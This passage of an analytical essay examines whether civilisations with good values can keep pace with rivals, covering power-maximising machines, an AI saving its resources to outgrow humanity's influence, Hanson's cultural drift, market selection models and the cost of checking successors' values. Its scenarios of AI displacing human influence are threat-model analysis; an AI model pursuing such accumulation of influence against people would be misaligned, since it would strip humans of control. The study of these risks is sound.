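Shulman's probe can carry its makers' values with almost no extra resources, but only if they know how to write those values down. Christiano considers not knowing how to do this the most important way the assumption could fail. If every sufficiently clever machine ended up wanting paper clips, building one would help only people who wanted paper clips. Large organisations could have a milder form of the same problem if they work much better when they pursue something simple and measurable. Carlsmith gives the example of clicks, which are easier to measure than goodness and so easier to optimise.

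Simple goals may also be easier to combine. Several machines with explicit goals could agree on a precise compromise and pursue it together before 99 groups of people had agreed on how to govern a joint project. Christiano does not expect this to be a large problem, because he thinks people have reasonably good ways of coordinating when they all want flexible influence.

Carlsmith distinguishes the difficulty of directing a machine towards a value from any disadvantage in the value itself. The difficulty might be mostly a research problem. Once people had solved it, every later machine could use the solution, and each probe would need few extra resources. But a rival that does not care what its successors value need not wait for that research or use resources to prevent value drift.

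### Moral limits

Some strategies are open only to agents willing to do wrong. Carlsmith mentions lying, as well as strategies that depend on suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Liberal societies have competed well over the past century, but he thinks that is too little evidence about all possible political systems. Dai suggests that a machine might even use cruel methods deliberately, so that kinder rivals could not copy them. Christiano does not think this is clearly possible.

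The disadvantage of such limits depends on the kind of contest. A civilisation sending probes to empty galaxies has nobody to deceive or exploit there, so honesty should slow it very little. Honesty could be a much greater disadvantage in negotiations or war. Rivals may have scruples too, as Carlsmith points out, and then neither side has the advantage.

Expansion could cause suffering even in an empty universe. One of Shulman's readers worried that the software controlling the probes might be able to suffer, which would create misery on a vast scale. Shulman answered that probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computing, so the harm would be small compared with the happiness that followed. This may satisfy people who add up all the good and bad in the future, but not those who think it wrong to build suffering machines for any purpose.

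### Frail beings

A civilisation that values human beings has to keep them alive, while a rival that cares only about paper clips could threaten to release a plague. Christiano notes that machines may also need people for their guidance. A machine instructed to do what certain people want needs those people to find out what that is. A rival could then manipulate what they want instead of killing them.

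People could protect themselves by living in isolation, though few would want to give up contact with everyone else. Christiano suggests that, in an extreme case, machines could store people safely and revive them later. He thinks this would work but would make most people very unhappy, and he is almost certain it will not be necessary. Machines may even be more vulnerable than people, since they depend on complicated infrastructure that an enemy could attack.

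### Time for reflection

Agents who think carefully before they act may lose to those who do not. According to a comment on *To reduce astronomical waste*, a civilisation alone in the universe could do its research first and launch later, but any rivals may launch while it is still thinking and take the space around it. Carlsmith adds that reckless agents could gain an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards.

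The obvious reply is to launch first and reflect afterwards. This is why Christiano wants influence to be flexible, and why it matters that Shulman's probes could wait for orders. People on Earth could spend a very long time discussing what to do with a galaxy their machines had already claimed. The expansion of the universe limits how long they could wait, because orders sent too late will never reach the most distant colonies, but Sandberg estimates that galaxy clusters will not separate for roughly 100 billion years.

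Some decisions cannot wait that long. A civilisation must decide what its probes may do on the way before it launches them, and it may have to respond to a threat or an offer before it understands the consequences. Resources also help with such decisions. Sandberg finds that a group with more resources can wait for better technology, whereas a weaker group has reason to launch early and in secret.

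### Rivals that want to burn resources

Carlsmith's main example is a power-maximiser that burns a whole galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. A civilisation that wanted to use the first galaxy would choose not to burn it.

In a simple model by Dai, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each burns some of its own half, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to the amounts burned. If both want to end up with as much as possible, each burns a quarter of a galaxy, and they split the new one equally. They remain equal, but each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy when it could have had a whole one if neither had burned anything.

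Now suppose that one player is a power-maximiser and burns its entire half. The other player's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29 per cent of the new galaxy. It finishes with about 0.59 of a galaxy and the power-maximiser with about 0.71, so it has fallen behind even though it played as well as its values allowed. If there were more galaxies to compete for, the gap could widen with each round.

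The model assumes that burning more resources always wins more, which may be false. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation spread across many stars could launch probes to the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and material. Their plan did not aim for the highest speed, but Sandberg's later calculations suggest that going faster soon takes much more energy. Suppose a civilisation can turn matter into energy perfectly. If it turns half its mass into probes and uses the rest to launch them, they travel at about 87 per cent of the speed of light. If it turns only a tenth into probes, they travel at 99.5 per cent, but there are only a fifth as many. Dust and radiation probably also limit how fast a probe can safely travel, and once both sides reach that limit, neither can gain by burning more to go faster.

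Dai objects that a power-maximiser could use the surplus to build more ships, or warships to escort them. He also doubts that colonists can launch directly across the universe. If they must travel in shorter hops, colonies along the way will keep finding new targets worth burning resources for. The size of the disadvantage therefore depends on facts about travel and war in space that nobody has established. Shulman's argument is strongest if a few launches from home can reach nearly everything.

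### Which rivals matter

A critic can always invent a rival with an advantage. One member of Carlsmith's audience called the strategy-stealing assumption obviously crazy, because an agent whose only goal was to solve a nearly impossible mathematical puzzle would need completely different strategies from everyone else. Carlsmith agreed that the assumption is false if it means that all values are equally competitive. He suggested that people ask instead whether their own values have any particular disadvantage against others.

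For a civilisation estimating its displacement risk, the assumption that good values can compete on equal terms need only hold against likely rivals, which may not include any that value burning galaxies. Good values may also have advantages over some others. Carlsmith also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

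This reply works best against the more exotic objections. It does little to answer the worry about moral limits, because rivals willing to lie or exploit others are already common, as are rivals that act before they think. Power-maximisers are a harder case, since selection might produce them.

### Costs that can wait and costs that cannot

The objections matter much more for some values than for others. A value is postponable if an agent can wait until the competition is over to pursue it and still get what it values. The clearest example is the wish to fill distant galaxies with happy people. Art and knowledge are also postponable for anyone who does not mind whether they come now or in 10 billion years. Keeping such values puts an agent at almost no competitive disadvantage, provided that it can pass them on reliably and hold its territory once it stops expanding.

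Waiting can become a disadvantage if territory is hard to defend. Shulman mentions plans to use a star system's energy slowly over trillions of years, because a colder universe would allow more computing with the same energy. An owner that feared invasion might have to use the energy sooner and get less from it, but it could still use the energy for something it valued.

Values concerning the people alive today, however, require spending now. Parents cannot put off raising their children until space has been settled. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources spends everything on future influence, while people spend only a tenth of their resources on it. The AI could then end up with nearly 10 per cent of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might partly reverse by taxing savers. But if people keep consuming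 most of their income as they get richer, so that their wealth grows more slowly than the AI's, their share will keep shrinking.

It therefore matters whether a burden stays fixed or grows with the civilisation. Setting aside Earth as a comfortable home for human beings would take up one planet, a negligible part of what a civilisation could reach, although someone would have to defend it. Requiring every colony to build comfortable homes before launching more probes would delay expansion at every stop along the frontier.

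Moral limits on how a civilisation expands also apply at every stop, so it cannot postpone them until the expansion is over. If it refuses to build probes that suffer, it must refuse from the first launch. Refusing puts it at a disadvantage only if painless probes are slower or less capable, but it must then accept that disadvantage for as long as the race lasts.

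## The view that values should change to fit the competition

When holders of a value can't postpone acting on it and it slows them down, they can accept the loss or change the value. Tim Tyler and Hanson both take the second option seriously, but they have different rivals in mind. Tyler is concerned with aliens that humanity's machines might meet in the distant future, and Hanson with religious communities that already exist and have large families.

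### A duty to humans as a handicap

Tyler claims that engineers could give an intelligent machine practically any goal. Machines might later compete, but a singleton could steer that competition towards its own goal. He also expects such goals to be fairly stable. Nothing inside the civilisation would then correct a goal that weakened the civilisation.

Several writers had proposed that machines should have a permanent duty to obey humans, so that humanity would last longer. Tyler argues that this duty could eventually become a handicap. Humans are poorly suited to space travel, so machines that had to keep them around would tend to stay on the home planet, where a large meteorite could destroy everything. Tyler adds that an enemy could exploit the machines' attachment to humans, as an alien in *Superman II* exploits Superman's concern for people. Tyler thinks that if two powerful agents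 with incompatible goals met, one would probably exclude the other eventually.

In *God's Utility Function*, Tyler measures weakness against whatever quantity nature as a whole tends to maximise, which he calls God's utility function. He considers entropy production (roughly, the rate at which usable energy turns into waste heat) the leading candidate, but he lists others and leaves the question open. An agent that maximised entropy production would closely resemble a power-maximiser that burns galaxies. Tyler thinks an early encounter with another civilisation is improbable, and he doesn't tell anyone to adopt this goal. He asks only that people think carefully about the long term before choosing a goal for their machines, because a mistake could permanently limit the civilisation.

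The duty would slow the machines very little if it only required them to keep Earth safe. *The Selfish Machine* describes the argument, known as instrumental convergence, that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. A machine devoted to humans would therefore have its own reasons to spread beyond one planet and deflect meteorites. An enemy could still hold humans hostage wherever they lived.

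Tyler's warning about permanence is more persuasive than his objection to this particular duty. If aliens are unlikely to appear soon, a civilisation could keep its duty to humans for now and revise it if it detects a rival in time. Lock-in, a state in which a civilisation's guiding values stay fixed for a very long time, would remove that option.

### Cultural drift

Hanson thinks that the values of rich modern societies are already failing, even without aliens. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) worries about rapid changes in moral norms. These changes are examples of what he calls cultural drift, a form of value drift that he expects to end in displacement.

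*Our Big Oops* compares culture to a car. A driver stays on the road only by seeing and steering well enough for the speed and the bends. Similarly, cultures stay adaptive, meaning that their habits help them leave successors, only if there is enough variety and selection among them. The faster their surroundings and their own norms change, the more variety and selection they need.

Hanson argues that conditions three hundred years ago were good for selection among cultures. The world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures that were reluctant to change, and its population doubled only about once in a thousand years. War, famine and disease were frequent, and neighbours soon replaced any culture that had gone wrong. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture that elites share across the world. Health, wealth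 and peace have weakened selection. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

Hanson thinks technology and business practices are improving faster than ever, because a company can try a new machine or sales method by itself, and the successful ones spread. Norms about marriage or schooling are harder to test, because anyone who departs from them alone loses others' approval. Selection on such norms works mainly between whole cultures, and few separate cultures remain.

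Some of the resulting change may be random. Hanson also suspects that people are returning to habits that suited foragers, because the pressures that turned foragers into farmers have eased. This would explain why people now have more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion, self-control and fertility.

Low fertility is Hanson's best evidence, because a culture whose members don't replace themselves must recruit or shrink. He also mentions mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation, but these could easily have other causes. *Cultural Evolution 2* points out that industrial societies prevailed over others because their advantage was enormous. It doesn't follow that selection would spread a moderately useful custom or remove a slightly harmful one. Peasant cultures may therefore have kept many bad norms for centuries and been less well adapted than Hanson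 supposes.

Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with him, calls the claim about innovation the weakest part of his argument. That claim relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, and Charles Jones, who wrote the paper Hanson cites, said his results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd, who studies cultural evolution, thinks that scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the economic research. Even if innovation continued, differences in birth rates could still change whose descendants populate the world.

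### The Amish and the Haredim

Hanson has in mind heirs such as the Amish, Christian communities in North America that restrict their use of technology, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews. He says their populations have doubled about every twenty years for over a century. Two more centuries at that rate would mean ten doublings, which multiply a population by 1,024. Three centuries would multiply it by 32,768.

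*Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* quotes figures of about 5,000 Amish in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013. Their population doubled about every sixteen years over that period, slightly faster than Hanson's rate. If it doubled every twenty years from 2013, it would reach 287 million in 2213 and 9.2 billion in 2313, more than today's world population.

The total depends heavily on the growth rate. If doubling took thirty years instead of twenty, the total in 2313 would be 287 million, one thirty-second as large. *Cultural Evolution 2* half-seriously estimates that, at a constant growth rate, the Amish would become a majority in the United States in about 400 years. If they doubled every twenty years and the number of other Americans stayed level, it would take little more than two centuries.

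High fertility might not last once such a group became large, because a community of several billion would itself be the wider society that a small community can keep apart from. Hanson himself expects the winners to build new rich, peaceful monocultures that drift in turn. Hanson (2026) warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find another way to drive adaptation. He and his critics could therefore agree that the high birth rates will end, and disagree only about whether this happens before or after the group becomes dominant.

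These groups have already kept growing through a century of great change, which supports his projection. The share of young Amish who leave has also fallen, from perhaps 18–24 per cent to 10–15 per cent. Amish families have more than six children on average. If a couple has six and 15 per cent leave, about five stay, and two-thirds would have to leave before the community stopped growing. A fall in family size is a greater threat to growth. With three children per couple and the same rate of leaving, the community would take nearly three generations to double.

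Values can also spread by persuasion. In *Cultural Rationality*, Hanson himself notes that much of the world has copied the successful West over the last few centuries. He compares the Amish to the early Christians, who grew equally fast for three centuries and came to dominate the Roman Empire. But the Christians won converts as well as having children. The Amish depend on keeping apart from outsiders, which protects their children from persuasion but makes it harder for the Amish to win converts.

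People who leave the fertile group could keep the majority culture from dying out. Suppose that couples in the fertile group always have six children and lose 15 per cent of them to the majority, while majority couples have 1.5 children. The majority culture then falls to about a fifth of the population and stays there, because the leavers keep replenishing it. If only 10 per cent leave, it falls to about 13 per cent. Both results depend on the two groups having generations of equal length and on nobody converting in the other direction.

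Hanson's projection also measures population, whereas displacement risk concerns resources. A culture that owned most of the land and capital could remain powerful long after becoming a minority. The new majority would also share some of the old one's values, since the Amish care about family, friendship and honesty too. In *Four Culture Fixes*, Hanson lists what he thinks is most at risk, including democracy, gender equality, sexual freedom, open inquiry and modern forms of art.

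The projection assumes that human-level AI does not arrive soon. If it did, machines could replace the missing workers and inventors, and the economy could keep growing. Hanson doubted that such AI would become cheap enough within the 50 to 100 years he thinks are left before innovation falls. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls this view quite pessimistic given recent progress.

### Hanson's remedies

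One of the four responses Hanson proposes in *Four Culture Fixes* is to found new communities that have many children and keep apart from the main culture, but preserve more of what it values. He admits that very few such groups succeed, and that the successful ones are likely to be religious.

A second remedy is to let profit-seeking companies control much more of life. Companies still compete, fail and copy one another, so Hanson thinks their culture evolves well even though individual companies decay. He would allow for-profit governments, let investors pay parents to raise children who will earn a profit, and let foundations reinvest everything they earn. Such foundations would grow until returns on capital fell to the economy's growth rate, and low returns would make investors care more about the distant future. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, $1,000 due in a century is worth about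 $8 today, but at 2 per cent it is worth about $138.

The other two remedies use betting markets. One market would estimate how much influence a group will have through its descendants and culture in a century or two, and the group would reward its leaders when the estimate rose. Few people are enthusiastic about leaving more successors, so Hanson suggests another goal that more people might consider sacred, such as having a million people living in space. A declining civilisation would take longer to reach that goal, so leaders who tried to bring the date forward would have to prevent the decline.

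In *The End of Culture*, he reduces the task to learning how to manage culture, building governments that achieve the goals people set for them, and persuading people to value adaptation. He considers the last the hardest. The Amish projection is little help in judging whether any of this would work, because the Amish grew without betting markets or for-profit government.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift* observes that modern values block almost every remedy, because people dislike cults, don't want profit to govern marriage and childhood, and remember the terrible results of earlier attempts to engineer whole cultures. For anyone who mainly wants to preserve truth-seeking, the essay suggests the smaller project of building something like medieval monasteries.

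### How much to give up

People who call for values to adapt may be proposing to change practices, to sacrifice lesser values for greater ones, or to accept whatever values win. These proposals differ greatly, so an argument for a modest change may not support a drastic one.

Changing practices is the least demanding option. If a society let foundations reinvest their income, or made it easier for parents to afford another child, it might become more competitive without abandoning anything it values for its own sake. The main questions are whether such reforms would work and what other effects they would have. But the people affected may disagree about what is only a practice. Hanson treats payments from investors to parents as a tool, while many others would consider it wrong to raise a child for someone else's profit.

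A society that sacrifices lesser values to protect greater ones still loses something. It might accept less leisure and more pressure to marry to preserve open inquiry. Hanson's best argument supports this kind of exchange. He writes that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk of displacement.

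Hanson considers an extreme version of this view in *Cultural Rationality*. Someone who expects the Amish or the Haredim to win might try to join their culture now, and even to believe in their God, much as conquered peoples often adopt their conquerors' culture. One objection is that a lineage that survives by dropping its values hasn't preserved them. Hanson answers that assimilation is rarely complete, and that merging part of a culture into a stronger one may give that part its best chance of surviving. He would resist a conqueror until resistance was hopeless, and then submit.

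This answer works best when the winning culture is open to outsiders. Hanson expects these groups to win partly because they keep outsiders' ideas away from their children, so a convert who loved open inquiry might have very little chance to pass it on. The calculation above also suggests that the losing culture could survive as a substantial minority, in which case joining the winners might sacrifice more than staying would.

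A much more extreme position is to accept whatever values win. In *Rational Culture*, Hanson imagines people who treat the values they grew up with as experiments, keeping or discarding them according to how well they help a culture leave successors. These people would study past cultures and adopt the priorities most likely to succeed. Their one fixed preference would be for adaptive descendants. Hanson expects such cultures to outcompete others, but he has found few people willing to go this far.

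The claim that maladaptive lineages disappear does not justify this step. It gives people a reason to survive if they want their descendants to do something besides survive, but people who would give up everything else have lost that reason. Hanson excuses people who don't care about influencing the distant future, but predicts that people like them will become rarer. This prediction doesn't show that the people who remain will have better values. Fully accepting the view that values should change to fit the competition would also reduce *r* to zero, but uselessly, because a civilisation with no distinctive values has none for a rival to displace.

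*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view the drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. The losses Hanson fears, such as less innovation and less liberty, are losses by the standards of the dying culture. He can consistently mourn and try to prevent them, but then he is defending particular values, and success in competition is only a means of preserving those values.

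Values that are adaptive now may also fail later. A speaker in The MIT Press Reader's *The Collapse Is Coming. Will Humanity Adapt?* complains that the philosopher Herbert Spencer led biologists to think of evolution as short-term adaptation instead of long-term survival. Hanson's market on influence in a century or two covers a longer period than most politicians consider, but it would still reward a group that flourished for two centuries and collapsed in the third.

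In reply to a similar worry, he says that even weak evidence should guide anyone who cares enough about adaptation. This is reasonable if the evidence mostly points one way, but his case and Tyler's case point in opposite directions. The Amish are growing in number on Earth while restricting technology and keeping to themselves, and a civilisation that copied them would be poorly prepared for Tyler's aliens. Machines built to match those aliens might not need large families or any people at all.

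## How far a small competitive disadvantage reaches

Before a civilisation gives up a value that slows it down, it needs to know how much it would lose by keeping that value. A disadvantage that compounds every year can eventually lose a civilisation nearly everything, but it may make almost no difference if the competition ends soon.

### A gap in growth rates

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and could each grow by 3 per cent a year. One does so. The other spends a tenth of its growth on its values, so it grows by 2.7 per cent. With continuous growth at a rate *g*, a group's wealth after *t* years is its starting wealth multiplied by exp(*gt*). Dividing the slower group's wealth by the faster group's leaves only the gap between the two rates, *s*:

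ratio after *t* years = starting ratio × exp(−*st*)

Here *s* is 0.3 per cent a year, or 0.003. After 100 years the ratio is exp(−0.3), or about 0.74, so the slower group holds about 43 per cent of the combined wealth. After 1,000 years the ratio is exp(−3), or about 0.05, so the slower group holds about 5 per cent. It is still about 500 billion times richer than at the start, so this is a case of Bostrom's slow shrinkage, in which the losers may never notice any hardship.

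Growth may not be able to continue for that long. Over 1,000 years at 3 per cent, the faster group's wealth multiplies by about ten trillion. If energy use started at humanity's present level and rose in step with wealth, it would reach about half the Sun's output. It is therefore more useful to ask how much growth remains than how many years. If the faster group grows by a factor *M* before growth stops, and the slower group always spends a fraction *f* of its own growth on its values, the final ratio of the slower group's wealth to the faster group's is *M* to the power −*f*. With *M* at ten trillion and *f* at a tenth, this again gives 0.05, whether the growth takes a thousand years or ten. If the slower group spent only a hundredth of its growth, it would finish with 43 per cent of the two groups' combined wealth.

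A one-time sacrifice does far less harm than permanently slower growth. If two groups started with equal wealth and one gave up a tenth of its share but then grew as fast as the other, it would always hold 47 per cent of their combined wealth. A head start also helps, but only for a time. A group that began ten times as rich as its rival and grew 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly would stay ahead for about 770 years.

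Luck can hide a small gap for even longer. Suppose chance shifts the difference between the two growth rates by about 2 percentage points in a typical year, independently of other years. The typical effect of luck on the logarithm of the ratio grows with the square root of time, while the effect of a steady gap grows in proportion to time. The effect of a 0.3-point gap exceeds that of luck after about 44 years, but a 0.03-point gap takes about 4,400 years to do so. Historians could therefore compare societies over several centuries and find no sign of a disadvantage that would eventually be decisive.

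### A gap in speed

A small disadvantage adds up differently in a race through space, because each galaxy has only one first arrival and the number of galaxies within reach is finite. Shulman guessed at a penalty of one part in a trillion. A probe with that penalty would be 0.01 light years behind a rival that had travelled ten billion light years, and at close to the speed of light it would arrive about four days late. Shulman considered this negligible beside accidents such as meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars. In endless space, though, the slower probes would be a trillion light years behind after a trillion trillion light years, and the faster ones would have enclosed them.

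A simplified calculation shows that larger penalties do matter in a finite universe. Suppose space does not expand and stars fill it evenly. Two civilisations start 10 light years apart at the same moment and spread in all directions, one 1 per cent more slowly than the other, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. The result depends on whether the faster civilisation can fly through the slower one's territory or must go round it.

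If it can fly through, the slower civilisation's best direction is directly away from its rival, where it has a lead of 10 light years. It keeps that lead until it has travelled a distance *r* at which

*r* / 0.99 = *r* + 10

which gives an *r* of 990 light years. In the opposite direction, towards its rival, it gets only about 5. Its territory is a ball some 995 light years across, which would contain about two million stars if they were as dense as they are near the Sun. Everything outside the ball goes to the faster civilisation.

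If the faster civilisation must go round the slower one's territory, its ships can at first fly straight to the edge. This works until their path only grazes the edge, about 70 light years from the slower civilisation's home, at right angles to the line between the two homes. From there the ships have to follow the edge as it moves outwards. Keeping up with it takes 0.99 of their speed, which by Pythagoras's theorem leaves the square root of 1 − 0.99², or about 0.14 of their speed, for moving sideways. They therefore travel about 7.02 light years outwards for every light year sideways.

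This path is a spiral whose distance from the slower civilisation's home grows exponentially with the angle turned. To meet behind the slower civilisation, the ships on each side must turn through another quarter of a circle, or π/2 radians. By then their distance is

70 × exp(7.02 × π/2) ≈ 4.3 million light years

and only then is the slower civilisation enclosed. That is further than the Andromeda galaxy, and more than 4,000 times as far as it would get if its rival could fly through. But it is still a tiny part of a region that extends for billions of light years.

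The same method gives the share that the slower civilisation would hold of everything within ten billion light years.

| Speed penalty | Share if the faster civilisation can fly through | Share if it must go round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| 0.1 per cent | almost nothing | about 15 per cent |
| one part in a million | almost nothing | about 49 per cent |
| one part in a trillion | about 50 per cent | about 50 per cent |

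A penalty as small as Shulman's, one part in a million, is harmless in either case. The outcome then depends almost entirely on whether a civilisation can keep others out of its territory, and that depends on weapons and distances in space.

The distance between the starting points matters as much as the penalty. If the two civilisations started a billion light years apart, the one that was 1 per cent slower would still hold about 46 per cent, even if its rival could fly through its territory. Being slightly slower is therefore most dangerous against rivals that start nearby, such as a breakaway group from the same planet.

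A civilisation whose economy grows more slowly can also spread through space more slowly. Suppose that probes fly at 90 per cent of the speed of light in hops of 10 light years, and that each new colony needs 20 years to build the next probes. The frontier then advances at about 32 per cent of the speed of light. If a civilisation's values make its colonies grow a tenth more slowly, building takes about 22 years and its frontier advances at 30 per cent of the speed of light, nearly 7 per cent slower than its rival's. If the probes instead flew 100 million light years in a single hop, the extra two years would reduce their average speed by only about two parts in a hundred million. How much a civilisation loses by growing slowly therefore depends heavily on whether probes can skip most stops.

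### What markets select for

Both calculations take the disadvantage as given. Economists have studied which traits cause one, at least among people who trade peacefully. An old argument, called the market selection hypothesis, is that markets move wealth towards those who make better decisions. Blume and Easley (2006) tested it in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, using a mathematical model of an economy whose traders differ in patience, beliefs about the future and tastes.

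Their main result covers complete markets, in which people can buy a claim on every possible future event. In such a market, provided that total resources stay within fixed bounds, only patience and beliefs decide who survives. For the simple case in which chance works the same way in every period, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two in a survival index:

survival index = log *β* − *I*

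The discount factor *β* measures patience. A trader with a *β* of 0.98 values a satisfaction due next year at 98 per cent of the same satisfaction now. The term *I* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an event's true probability to the probability the trader gave it, averaged over the events that occur. A trader with perfectly accurate beliefs has an *I* of zero. If a trader's index is below the highest in the economy, that trader's consumption falls towards zero.

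Suppose the events are tosses of a fair coin. One trader has a *β* of 0.98 but believes that heads comes up 60 per cent of the time, which makes *I* about 0.020 and the index about −0.041. Another has accurate beliefs but a *β* of 0.95, which makes the index about −0.051. The accurate trader vanishes, because the first trader's greater patience more than makes up for the mistaken belief. The gap between two indexes works much like the gap *s* between two growth rates. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's halves about every 65 tosses.

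Tastes in this model mean how much satisfaction a trader gets from consuming a given amount, which also determines how much risk the trader will accept. When markets are complete, tastes affect how quickly a low-index trader vanishes but not whether it happens. Traders in such markets exchange claims until nobody can gain without someone else losing. After that, the satisfaction a low-index trader would get from one more unit keeps rising relative to what a high-index trader would get. Because the total supply is limited, the high-index trader's satisfaction from one more unit cannot fall to zero, so the low-index trader's must rise without limit. This happens only as the low-index trader's consumption approaches zero.

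This supports the view that people with good values can compete on equal terms. A trader who wants wealth for music and one who wants it for paper clips have the same index if they are equally patient and well informed. The model also makes precise the difference between values that allow waiting and those that don't. People who want to spend on those alive today behave like impatient traders, and in the model even slight impatience eventually drives a trader out.

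A trader can also survive without keeping a large share. Blume and Easley count a trader as a survivor if their consumption keeps returning to some positive level, even if it is there for only a vanishing fraction of the time. A trader must have the highest index to survive, but may still not survive if others have the same index. A civilisation that matched its rivals in patience and knowledge could still lose most of its wealth through a long run of bad luck.

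The result changes when markets are incomplete, which is the realistic case for the far future, since nobody today can buy a claim that pays out if a particular culture declines in the year 3000. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how accurate traders can lose in such a market. Traders who are too optimistic about an asset push up its price. The accurate traders see that it is a poor investment, so they consume more now and save less. This is the right choice by their own standards, but their wealth dwindles and the optimists take over. Tastes can also matter when markets are incomplete, since they influence how much people save and which risks they take.

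Other studies of incomplete markets have similarly mixed results. Beker finds that either the more patient trader or the more accurate one can be eliminated, and that sometimes both survive. Coury finds that such markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never become accurate, however patient the traders are. A civilisation could therefore be displaced because its rivals' overconfidence happened to help them.

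The limit on total resources also matters, because an expanding civilisation might exceed it. Kogan and Ross show that the hypothesis holds if total resources are bounded or if traders' aversion to risk, measured relative to their wealth, is bounded. It does not extend much further, and outside those cases survival depends on how traders' forecasting errors compare with their attitudes to risk.

Relaxing a different assumption improves the outlook for traders at a disadvantage. In the standard model, a single preference determines both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to move consumption between years. The economist Borovička separated the two and found that traders with distorted beliefs can survive and even dominate, as QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains. An earlier version, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous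 Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (2011), reports that both traders can survive permanently under plausible assumptions. A steady disadvantage then need not reduce a trader's share to nothing, because people may change how much they save as their share shrinks.

All these models assume that property is secure, and most assume that traders live forever with the same preferences. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, also warn against treating them as models of biological evolution, since wealth moves between traders through exchange and nothing in the models corresponds to genes. The models are good evidence about rivals who trade, but they cannot show what happens when a stronger neighbour seizes property, or when a civilisation's heirs have different preferences from its founders.

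### Whether values can be copied unchanged

A patient civilisation gains nothing by waiting if its values change before it can act on them. Shulman argued that machines can avoid such changes more easily than living things, which pick up errors whenever they reproduce. A machine can store several copies of its instructions, compare them and correct any copy that differs from the majority.

Suppose a machine keeps three copies, and between checks each copy has an independent probability *p* of an error at a given digit. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail at the same digit. Each of the three possible pairs fails with probability *p*², so the probability of a wrong majority is about 3*p*². If *p* is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion.

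Extra copies help a great deal. With seven copies, an error goes uncorrected only if at least four fail at the same digit, which has a probability of about 35*p*⁴. Even if an instruction were a billion digits long and machines checked it a billion times, the chance of any uncorrected error would be about 1 in 30,000. Seven copies of such an instruction would fit on an ordinary memory card. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a computer virus or a deliberate edit by an engineer could change every copy, however many there were.

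Bostrom noted that perfect copying does not prevent the changes that come from learning. A country can keep the text of its constitution unchanged while its judges come to read it differently. Shulman later accepted that error correction does not prevent every change that learning could bring, but he pointed out that it allows the same program to be preserved for eons and used to judge later changes. For example, a civilisation could keep a copy of its original machine and consult it before approving any successor.

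Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make this kind of stability possible. It could preserve detailed descriptions of many different values without error. It could also staff institutions that would very likely pursue those values competently for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Human institutions change partly because their officials die and are replaced by people with other priorities, and machines could remove that source of change.

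They claim that lock-in would be feasible, but this leaves open whether anyone would choose it and how it would fare against competitors. If lock-in covered every power at once, it could end the competition early, before a gap in growth had much time to compound. If only one civilisation locked in its values, it would be safe from value drift, but its rivals could still outgrow it.

### The price of checking successors

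People who expect competition to keep shaping values object that stability brings a competitive disadvantage. An agent that postpones acting on its values must keep checking that its successors share them, which is unnecessary for an agent that is happy for any successor to hold power. One defender of this objection estimated a probability of more than 30 per cent that at least some competition will continue indefinitely.

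The disadvantage extends beyond the design of new machines. An agent that fears change may also avoid unfamiliar experiences, or hesitate to make many copies of itself in case they turn against it. The defender compares this to countries whose colonies eventually broke away. Some of those colonies became very powerful, and through them their careless founders had more influence than cautious countries that never sent anyone abroad. Carelessness should help most where there are many unclaimed resources or entirely new kinds of technology, because speed matters most there and checking is hardest.

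Carelessness about successors' values is also a disadvantage, because agents that produce faithful successors will, by definition, have more descendants like themselves. The defender therefore expects competition to favour some intermediate degree of faithfulness, which would vary with circumstances. Values would keep changing, but not necessarily towards those of a single best competitor. Animals still carry traits that are hundreds of millions of years old, although they have competed harshly all that time.

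A critic replied that advanced machines would need very few resources to check that a successor shared their goals. Once they had worked out how to pass on those goals, they could apply the solution to every later design, and a thousand years on the check might take a trivial amount of energy. A mistake could create an enemy, so an agent that wanted paper clips would willingly use ten times the usual resources to avoid building a successor that wanted something else. The critic expected only a handful of redesigns before the problem was solved, and so very little selection.

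The defender answered that checking minds may get harder as they become more advanced. A very advanced mind could probably check a human-sized mind in minutes, but it might struggle to check one as advanced as itself. If each new kind of mind needed new methods, there would never be a general solution, and careful agents would have to keep devoting resources to checking.

The disagreement is largely about how many times the loss recurs. Suppose two civilisations start with equal wealth, and the careful one loses 1 per cent of its wealth at each redesign while its careless rival loses nothing. After 10 redesigns, the careful civilisation still has about 47 per cent of their combined wealth. After 300, it has about 5 per cent, the same as the group that spent a tenth of its growth on its values for 1,000 years. Nobody knows whether 10 or 300 redesigns is closer to the truth, because nobody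 has built a machine that designs its own successors without human help.

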